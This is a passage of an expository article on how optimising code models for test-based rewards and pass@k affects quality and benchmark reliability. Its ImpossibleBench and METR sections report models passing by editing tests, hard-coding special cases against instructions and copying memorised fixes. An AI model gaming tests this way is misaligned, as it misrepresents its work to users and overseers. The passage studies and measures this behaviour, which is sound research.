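The protection weakens if tangled programs score even slightly higher than clear ones. Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and the clear program earns 0.9 and the tangled one 1. With β = 0.5, the ratio of clear to tangled programs drops from 2 to about 1.6. With β = 0.1, it drops to about 0.7, so tangled programs outnumber clear ones.

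Without a penalty, a reward that does not distinguish clear programs from tangled ones can still change the proportions of each. Clear and tangled programs that pass have the same advantage, but training reinforces whichever kind the model samples more often. In the simplest mathematical model of this process, which has one adjustable number per program, the more common kind becomes even more common relative to the other. Training can therefore strengthen an existing tendency to write either clear or tangled code.

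Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine when a KL penalty protects what people want. If the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty can raise true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn a very high average reward by occasionally producing outputs with very large errors. The penalty stays small because the model barely differs from the original, yet the model is no more useful. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this. Test-based rewards usually range from 0 to 1, which should rule out this particular failure. The light-tailed result is less secure because it requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues think often fails in practice.

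*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different penalty, which compares how often the new and original models reach each situation and take each action in it. Training with this penalty provably improves true reward, and it prevented reward hacking better than the standard penalty in several test environments. The paper defines reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the original model's level, so it tests for degradation, meaning a loss compared with the starting point.

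According to a later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty's strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between score and true reward in the original model's behavior. The penalty has 44% of its full strength at a correlation of 0.9 and 95% at 0.3. The stronger penalty keeps the new model close to the original and limits how far the score can rise. The guarantee also covers only total true reward, so if that counts both correctness and readability, a large gain in correctness can satisfy the guarantee while the code becomes harder to read.

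## Scoring by the best of several attempts

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes. When k is large, the score barely reflects how often the model succeeds, so reliability on a single attempt can go unmeasured.

The slope of the formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, shows how much the score rises for a small rise in p, the success rate per attempt:

slope = k(1 − p)^(k−1).

At k = 1 the slope is always 1, so a point gained on any problem counts the same. At k = 10 it depends heavily on how hard the problem is:

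| Success rate per attempt, p | pass@10 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 9.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.401 | 6.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.893 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.9999999999 | 0.00000001 |

Raising a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5% to 6% adds six points to pass@10 on that problem. Raising it from 90% to 91% adds less than a hundred-millionth of a point, even though both changes help a user who makes one request equally. Training on pass@10 therefore does little to improve the model's success rate on problems it already solves most of the time.

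### A reversed ranking

Suppose system A succeeds half the time on every problem, while system B always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. A stricter measure, usually written pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts pass, which is p^k for a single problem where each attempt passes with probability p.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
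| pass@2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| pass@3 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| pass@10 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| pass^10 (all ten pass) | 0.001 | 0.80 |

System A takes the lead at three attempts and has an almost perfect score at ten, but it would almost never solve the same problem ten times in a row. The average pass rate is not enough to calculate pass^10, the probability that all ten attempts succeed. System B has an average pass rate of 0.8, and 0.8^10 is 0.107, but its pass^10 is 0.80 because it always fails on the same problems.

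System A might have no skill. If the problems were yes-or-no questions, flipping a coin would earn the same scores. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on health records, warns that pass@k can overstate ability in this way when there are few possible answers. Guessing matters less in programming because a random program rarely passes a test suite.

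Rankings also reverse with real programs. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 13,000 competitive programming problems, once with the ordinary reward for each attempt and once for pass@8. On the test problems, the two models scored:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
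| Ordinary | 26.2% | 35.1% | 39.8% |
| For pass@8 | 20.6% | 41.7% | 51.8% |

The drop in the single-attempt score (pass@1) varied. On the easier part of TACO, another programming benchmark, training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by only 0.3 points and raised pass@100 by 10.7.

### How training for pass@k works

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt for its own result. Tang and colleagues reward an attempt for what it adds to its group:

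1. The model writes k programs for a problem, and each gets a reward that depends on whether it passes the tests. The programming experiments used 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The examples below use 1 and 0 for simplicity, which only halves the credits.
2. The group's score is the highest reward in it.
3. The procedure removes one program at a time and finds the highest reward among the others. The program's credit is the amount by which the score drops without it.
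4. Training makes each program more likely in proportion to its credit.

If one of eight programs passes, it gets a credit of 1 and the other seven get 0. If two pass, removing either one still leaves a program that passes, so every credit is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This procedure reproduces the slope of pass@k with respect to p. A passing program earns credit only if the other k − 1 programs all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Summing this over the k programs gives k(1 − p)^(k−1). With eight attempts, the chance of exactly one success is 28% when p is 0.05, 3% when p is 0.5, and less than one in a million when p is 0.9.

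Like the ordinary reward, this credit doesn't depend on how clear the program is. If the tangled `unique` is the only program in its group that passes, it gets all the credit.

Because so many credits are zero, the training signal is noisy. One variant subtracts the group's average credit from each attempt's credit, so a lone success among eight gets 7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. Tang and colleagues prove that this effectively trains for pass@7 instead of pass@8. The variant, combined with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 56.3% on pass@100, compared with 41.1% for ordinary training, but lost 2.3 points on pass@1.

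In this method, k must equal the number of programs in the group. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, remove that restriction by drawing n programs and averaging over every possible group of k. In the basic version, a passing program gets a reward of k/n. A failing program gets k/n times the chance that a random group containing it also contains a success. With 16 programs and k = 8, a single success gets 0.50 and each failure gets 0.23. When half the programs pass, successes get 0.5000 and failures get 0.4999, so training barely distinguishes them. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that these estimators can overstate an attempt's contribution, and proposes a replacement.

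*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also forms groups of k answers and gives every answer in a group the same reward, then derives a formula that removes the need to sample the groups. In the case plotted, with 32 answers per problem, the training signal is strongest on problems the model solves 25% of the time, compared with 50% in ordinary training.

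### Why pass@1 can fall

When Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B for pass@8 instead of pass@1, its pass@16 on HumanEval rose from 61.0% to 71.9%, but its pass@1 fell from 37.7% to 35.8%. The two measures moved in opposite directions even though raising the chance that a single attempt solves any given problem raises both.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflict to averaging over problems. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a change that helps with one can hurt with another. Suppose that half the problems have a success rate of 0.05 and half have 0.90, and that an update moves these rates to 0.06 and 0.88. Average pass@1 falls from 47.5% to 47.0%, while average pass@10 rises from 70.1% to 73.1%. Training for pass@10 would therefore favor an update that training for pass@1 would oppose.

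The gradient of a score is the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise that score fastest. Barakat and colleagues compare the gradients of pass@1 and pass@8 by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and negative when a small step along one lowers the other score. They trained a small mathematics model for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested it on 500 problems that it had not trained on:

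| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine of the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.07% | 83.80% | +0.032 |
| 250 | 69.19% | 85.01% | −0.154 |
| 500 | 67.67% | 85.45% | −0.246 |

The model gained 1.65 points on pass@8 but lost 2.40 on pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt. A separate check on an 8-billion-parameter model also fits the explanation. The gradients of 86 hard problems mostly pointed against the average pass@1 gradient, while those of 464 easy problems mostly pointed with it. But the check left out problems of medium difficulty, so the conflict may be weaker in ordinary training data.

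Training for pass@k can raise pass@1 as well if updates that help with hard problems also help with easy ones. It can also help when ordinary training stalls because the model almost never succeeds. On a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, Walder and Karkhanis found that Gemma 2 9B reached a pass@1 of 2.0% with ordinary training and 26.7% when trained for pass@8. They also trained a model for pass@8 first and then switched to pass@1, which improved its pass@k for larger k without lowering its pass@1.

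Chen, Qin and colleagues found the same order effective on a set of logic and arithmetic puzzles. These are the pass@1 scores of two sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| For pass@1 | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| For pass@k | 17.9% | 44.5% |
| For pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% | 46.8% |

The smaller model gained a lot and the larger one very little. Whether pass@k training harms single-attempt performance seems to depend on the model, the problems and when in training it is used.

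### What training for single attempts can lose

Ordinary training can have the opposite drawback of lowering the best-of-several score. As a model concentrates on its most successful approach, it may stop using unusual ones that occasionally work. In the programming experiments of Tang and colleagues, pass@8 fell as ordinary training went on.

It is uncertain how often reinforcement learning makes a model score better with few attempts but worse with many. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compared nine public models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Only one showed both a reliable lead with few attempts and a reliable loss with many. That result was narrow, and it disappeared after a correction for multiple tests.

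The reversal also depended on the limit on response length. When one model was tested on the same 1,000 problems at two limits, there was no reversal at 8,000 tokens but a statistically supported one at 32,000. At the lower limit, the original model ran out of space on 30.6% of its attempts and the trained one on 12.2%, so part of the trained model's advantage came from giving shorter answers.

With the higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found reversals in two small models but not in two larger ones. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. The original small model solved each of two problems from a 2024 mathematics contest in 14 of 128 attempts. One of the trained models solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second.

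*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that such losses are unavoidable when a model chooses among several strategies and each strategy solves some problems that no other can. Making one strategy more likely makes another less likely, so any gain in pass@1 lowers success on some problem. The result applies to a simplified model of training, and it does not hold if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

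A method can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, or the reverse, so reporting a single value of k can hide a loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends reporting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about what a model can do at all, and never switching between them without saying so.

### Who picks the winner

Pass@k is the right target when a reliable verifier checks every attempt and the user receives one that passes, because it is then the success rate of the whole system. A proof checker such as Lean can reject ninety-nine bad proofs and accept the hundredth, and the failures use up only time and computing power. With such a verifier, system A is better than system B because it solves 99.9% of problems within ten attempts, and needs about two on average, while system B never solves a fifth of them.

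*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) states the general principle that training should target the value of the whole set of answers under the procedure that will use them. Details of that procedure, such as the number of attempts k, matter. Walder and Karkhanis generally got the best pass@k when they trained for the same k, or the nearest value they had tried.

The argument fails when no such verifier exists and a person has to choose. If they cannot tell which of system A's programs work and pick one at random, they get a working one half the time, which is system A's pass@1. Careful review helps, but it takes time and is least effective on the hard problems that pass@k training emphasizes.

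Suppose a reviewer reads up to ten programs in turn and takes the first that looks right, accepting 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. On a problem where each program has a 5% chance of being correct, pass@10 is 40%. But because most of the programs are wrong, the reviewer ends up with a correct one only 18% of the time, a wrong one 75% of the time, and none the other 7%. On a problem where each program has a 50% chance of being correct, about 82% of the programs the reviewer accepts are correct.

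These acceptance rates are invented, and a skilled reviewer with good tools might do much better. Barakat and colleagues add that pass@1 still matters in practice because many systems have limited time and money for extra attempts, lack a reliable verifier for some requests, or need a good first answer to fall back on. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) even calls pass@1 "the deployment metric".

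### Measuring consistency

Pass@1 has a blind spot of its own. A score of 80% could come from a model that always solves the same four-fifths of the problems or from one that fails unpredictably on a fifth of its attempts at each problem. Pass^k separates these cases. An evaluator who draws n attempts, of which c pass, can estimate it as

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of all groups of k that consist entirely of successes. If five of six attempts pass, the estimate of pass@1 is 0.83 and that of pass@4 is 1, but that of pass^4 is only 5/15 = 0.33.

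*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to tasks most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three close variants. Each of 18 models attempted every prompt six times. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model succeeds on all 16 attempts when it tries each of a family's four prompts four times.

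| Model | pass@1 | pass^4, single prompt | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single attempt (pass@1) and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. The stricter measure hardly changes the order of the models, but a small difference in pass@1 can be a large one for someone who relies on a model repeatedly.

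Part of the widening is arithmetic. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were spread at random, a pass@1 of 95.6% would give it a family pass^4 of about 49%. Its actual 80.5% is much higher because its failures cluster on particular prompts. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half comes from varying results on the same prompt. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures are on a few prompts that it almost always gets wrong, a pattern similar to system B's.

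The percentages also don't measure how often models fail at everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one earlier model fail. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score by 4.4 points. None of the tasks involves building software, so the benchmark doesn't measure how consistent coding agents are.

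Training for pass^k would bring its own bias. The slope of p^k is k·p^(k−1), which at k = 10 is 3.9 for a problem with p = 0.9 and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for one with p = 0.05. Training would therefore strongly push the model to perfect what it can nearly do, with almost no push to start solving hard problems.

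## Programs that pass the tests and are wrong

Pass@k and pass^k both count passes, so a false positive raises them as much as a correct program does. The hard-coded `unique` was a made-up example, but researchers found many real false positives in the output of automatic program repair tools before language models could write useful code.

### Repair tools that deleted the problem

A generate-and-validate repair tool takes a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It makes small edits, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program, and reports a patch once some version passes every test. GenProg, the best known of these tools, keeps the versions that pass more tests and recombines their edits. Its developers reported patches for 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

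Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the patches from GenProg and two similar tools:

| Tool | Defects tried | Reported fixed | Patch really passes the tests | Patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

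The first drop came from errors in the test scripts. Some checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually means it finished without an error, and ignored what it printed. The second drop came from gaps in the tests. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. Deleting a feature that crashes stops the crash, and the tests can still pass if they barely use that feature. Some patches also removed security checks or introduced new buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

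Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much the elaborate search had contributed. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other tools. An earlier study had reported that people could maintain GenProg's patches with less effort than human-written ones. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising if most of the patches only delete code.

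GenProg produced no patches when rerun with stronger tests on the defects it had patched wrongly. One likely reason is that it could not express the correct patches. A later tool could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could do so for only 3 of those 20.

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability c and a false positive with probability f. A system that stops at the first pass then returns a correct program with probability

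c / (c + f).

If 20% of the generated programs are correct and 2% are wrong but pass the tests, 91% of the accepted programs are correct. If only 0.1% are correct and 2% are still wrong but pass, that share falls to 5%. More attempts raise the chance that at least one program passes, but they do not raise the share of passing programs that are correct. The same test suite can therefore be adequate for problems a model usually solves and nearly useless for problems it almost never solves. Language models produce correct programs much more often than GenProg did, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs.

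Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same problem with two separate test suites. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short C programs from students' homework. An instructor wrote the first suite from the assignment, and a tool generated most of the second from a reference solution. GenProg and a similar repair tool built patches that passed the instructor's tests. The median patch from each repair tool then passed 75% of the tests in the second suite.

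The repair tools produced worse patches when they had only a quarter or half of the instructor's tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break something than to fix it. The students had overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than they did. The students could see how many tests their homework passed, but not the tests themselves.

Automatically generating more tests did not work well as a remedy for these tools. Patches built using the generated suite did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built using the instructor's tests did on the generated suite. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried extra generated tests on 224 bugs in real Java projects and found that they could change a patch but were not effective at making a wrong one right.

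### Coverage and added tests

ChatGPT once wrote a program like this for a HumanEval task that asks for the distinct elements two lists share, in increasing order:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The last line turns the sorted list back into a set, which has no guaranteed order. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show that it passes tests like the first three below and fails the fourth, which they added:

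| Lists | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

Python usually stores a small set in eight slots and places each whole number by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore happen to come out in order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out before 1 and 6.

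Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Every test in the table executes every line of `common`, so any one of them gives full coverage. Coverage shows which code ran, but not whether the inputs would have exposed a mistake.

More tests help if they include inputs on which the program fails. A program that is wrong on a fraction q of inputs passes n randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − q)^n. If q is 1%, the program passes 10 tests 90% of the time and 764 tests 0.05% of the time. A program that fails on one input in a million still passes 764 tests 99.9% of the time.

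HumanEval+, the extended benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, has an average of 764 tests per task, compared with 9.6 in the original HumanEval by their count. For each task, they gave ChatGPT the reference solution and asked for about 30 difficult inputs. A program then made about a thousand more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating a list item. For about half of the tasks, hand-written conditions filtered out inputs that the task did not allow. A model's program counts as correct if it gives the same answers as a reference solution that the researchers had rewritten and checked.

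GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on HumanEval+, and almost every other result fell too. The ranking also changed. ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama had tied at 73.2% on HumanEval, just ahead of Phind-CodeLlama, also open, at 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama led the three at 67.1%, followed by WizardCoder-CodeLlama at 64.6% and ChatGPT at 63.4%.

A few well-chosen tests did most of the work. The researchers looked for small sets of added tests that met various goals, and scored GPT-4 on each:

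| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough added to match the full set's branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough added to catch the same deliberately planted bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough added to catch the same wrong programs from other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All added tests | 764.1 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per task, chosen because they caught other models' mistakes, account for four-fifths of GPT-4's drop, while tests chosen for branch coverage account for one-fifth. Because the most effective tests in this comparison were selected using earlier models' failures, they might catch fewer errors in a later model that makes different mistakes.

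HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong or too slow for 18 of its 164 tasks. One solution checks dates with a condition of the form "the month has 30 days and the day is below 1 or above 30". Python groups the "and" first, so the condition rejects the 31st of every month, including December 31. None of the original tests exposed this error. New tests generated from that solution would penalize correct programs.

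Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) rewrote all 164 HumanEval tasks as HumanEvalNext in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*. Ten open models scored on average 31.2 percentage points lower on HumanEvalNext than on the original, with a median drop of 26.0. One of them, CodeQwen1.5-7B, fell from 87.2% to 11.0%. The average drop for the same models on HumanEval+ was 11.3 points. But HumanEvalNext also has harder problems, clearer descriptions and fewer worked examples, so its larger drop does not measure how many wrong programs the original tests passed. Memorization may also contribute to the drop. One original task gives the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15 instead of 8, and ChatGPT repeated that error in 2023.

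### What models do when they see the tests

A model can't see HumanEval's scoring tests, but a coding agent in a real project can usually read the project's tests. MBPP, another set of Python problems, includes each task's three original tests in the prompt.

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, tested how this affects what models write. They gave five fairly small models 148 difficult Python tasks, with no tests, about half of them, or all of them. In some versions the prompt also forbade the model from using the tests to write its code. These are the pass@1 scores of three of the models, always on the full set of tests:

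| What the prompt contained | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 23.6% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| Half the tests | 42.6% | 41.2% | 39.5% |
| Half the tests, use forbidden | 39.9% | 40.5% | 37.8% |
| All the tests | 54.7% | 50.7% | 49.2% |
| All the tests, use forbidden | 56.8% | 50.0% | 52.4% |

The models scored roughly twice as high when they could see all the tests, and forbidding them to use the tests made little difference to the scores. Under the ban, three of the five models, including Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote code that stayed much closer to what they had written without tests. They seem to have changed less of their code while still taking the details they needed from the tests.

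Much of the gain was probably legitimate. One task is to get data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, the models wrote code for an ordinary file path, but the tests showed that the local file had to be given as an address beginning with `file://`. A programmer would also use the tests to settle this. Scores also rose when half of the tests stayed hidden, which memorizing the visible answers could not explain.

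Seeing the tests sometimes made programs worse. In one task, a model copied an empty dictionary from a test into its program as a default value. This kept the program from raising a required error, so it failed a test that the model's program had passed when the model saw only half the tests. In another task, Phi-4 divided its program into four small functions when it saw no tests, but wrote one flat block with at most one helper function when it saw them, and both versions passed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues call this "quick and dirty" programming. They found it in several tasks, but they had picked those tasks because the outputs differed a lot, so their study can't show how common it is. They saw no overfitting to weak tests, perhaps because these tests were unusually thorough.

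A passing program in that study could be right or wrong. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed this ambiguity by changing tests so that they contradict the task. For `unique`, they might change the second test to

```python
assert unique([-4, -4, 7]) == [-4, -4, 7]
```

Only a program that violates the description can now pass the tests. The prompt included instructions to follow the description, to point out faulty tests and not to edit them. The pass rate on these tasks therefore measures how often a model passes by disobeying its instructions.

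GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 2.9% of similarly altered short problems from LiveCodeBench. To pass, some models mainly edited the tests, while others more often wrote special cases into the program. More capable models generally passed more often, though newer Claude models passed less often than an older one.

The rates depended heavily on the setup. On short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop if a test was wrong. On SWE-bench tasks with the same kind of contradiction, a stricter prompt reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%. An explicit option to hand the problem to a person lowered GPT-5's rate to 9% but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to almost zero, but models solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting models resubmit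 after a failure raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary tasks and from 33% to 38% on impossible ones.

These figures measure what models do when they can pass only by cheating, so they do not show how often passes on ordinary tests come from cheating. A language model wrote the altered tests, and the researchers could not check the ones for the short problems against standard solutions.

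The problem persists in newer models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, cheated on software tasks at the highest rate of any publicly available model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR was trying to estimate the length of the tasks the model could complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR considered none of the figures robust. METR's tasks differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the cheating rates are not comparable.

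### Tests that demand unstated details

A test suite can also reject correct programs. If the tests for `unique` imported a helper function called `drop_repeats`, the clear version would fail because it has no function of that name. Someone who had seen the original solution would know to include it.

Benchmarks built from pull requests are prone to this because developers write the tests to check one particular change, not every possible solution. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it listed overly specific tests and vague descriptions among the faults of SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 for the new version.

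Many faults survived. Before it stopped reporting scores on the subset in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asks the code-checking tool pylint to read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions.
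- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems in a function. The task describes one, and the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage on such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. One needed a Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly require, and the model recalled in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies about the benchmark. All the models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

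The faulty tasks, about 82 or 16.4% of the benchmark, also make very high scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified and failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones, unless someone had repaired them. It could have guessed some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but memorization is a plausible explanation for many. An over-strict test thus lowers the score of a model that solves the problem independently, but not the score of one that remembers the answer.

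OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so its audit was suited to finding tests that reject good solutions. The sample would not have included a task that every model passes because its tests are too weak.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that recommendation too five months later, in July 2026. The best models' score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final judgment, classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken, while the engineers, five to a task, classed 249 (34.1%) that way. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

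The audit distinguishes four faults, and they affect scores differently:

| Fault | What can happen | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A correct solution fails | Lowers it |
| Description omits a requirement | A reasonable solution fails | Lowers it |
| Misleading description | A solution that follows it fails | Lowers it |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes | Raises it |

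Of these faults, only low test coverage produces false positives. The agents' review found it in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), while the engineers considered it the main fault in 69 (9.4%). So most of the broken tasks made models look worse than they were, except where a model remembered or guessed the missing detail.

This probably happened quite often. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it solved 587 tasks. The engineers left 482 tasks unflagged or cleared, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Even if it passed all 69 with low coverage, it also passed at least 36 whose main fault should have made them harder. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI warned of evidence of memorization on this benchmark in its launch announcement for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models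 copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The faults cannot explain the whole rise, though. The score rose by 57 points, and the tasks the engineers called broken make up 34.1% of the benchmark, so at least 23 points must have come from tasks in which they found no serious fault. Low coverage could account for at most 9.4 points by their count, and probably less, since weak tests would have helped the earlier models too.

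That count may be too low. Reviewers notice a missing function name when good solutions fail, but they can easily overlook a missing test when everything passes. The maintainers in METR's study of SWE-bench Verified rejected some passing patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI published its conclusions from both audits but not the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot use its findings to recalculate a model's score with the broken tasks excluded.

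## Does optimisation cause the decline?

AI-written code can be slow, insecure or hard to change for reasons unrelated to test scores. Models learn from human code, which often has the same faults, as the original SusVibes programs did. A model may also lack the skill to write better code, or may not have been prompted to write it. GPT-5.5 wrote cleaner code under a different SlopCodeBench prompt, which suggests that the prompt can be a cause.

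### An experiment that could decide

One way to separate these causes is to take a single base model and train two copies of it. The first copy earns reward only for passing tests. The second also earns reward for some other quality, such as readability. Both get the same tasks, tests, prompts and number of training steps. The researchers then compare the two copies with each other and with the untrained model. Each explanation predicts a different result:

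| Cause of the poor quality | Effect of training on tests alone | Effect of adding the quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Habits learned from human code | Quality stays the same | Quality rises |
| Weak ability | Quality stays the same | Quality stays the same |
| Optimization for tests | Quality falls | Quality stays up |

The researchers would also test whether the prompts contribute to the decline by running all three models with and without an instruction to write good code. If the decline occurs mainly because the prompts don't ask for good code, adding the instruction should remove most of it. The decline could also have several causes at once.

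Code quality has to be compared at equal pass rates, preferably on tasks that all the models solve. Suppose a model writes clean code for 80% of the easy tasks it solves and 40% of the hard ones. Before training it solves 50 easy tasks, and afterwards it solves the same 50 plus 30 hard ones. The clean share of its working programs falls from 80% to 65%, even though its code for each kind of task is as clean as before.

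The measure of quality should also be independent of the reward. A model trained against a code analyzer may learn to score well on it without writing code that people find clearer. Human readers would be a better check, as would a second programmer who has to extend the code. Several training runs per copy would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Summaries, solutions and proofs

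Researchers ran something close to this experiment on news summaries in 2017. ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with one that a person wrote. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to imitate human summaries. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, either for ROUGE alone or for ROUGE and imitation together. For 100 articles, five people rated each model's summary from 1 to 10:

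| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 4.18 |
| ROUGE and imitation | 39.87 | 7.04 |

Training for ROUGE alone gave the highest score and the least readable summaries, which often ended in sentence fragments. The model could write better summaries, since it had done so before this training and still did when the imitation objective was kept. The training therefore made the summaries worse, and the raters played no part in the reward. But fragments can raise a word-overlap score much more easily than they can make a program pass its tests, so this result is weak evidence about code.

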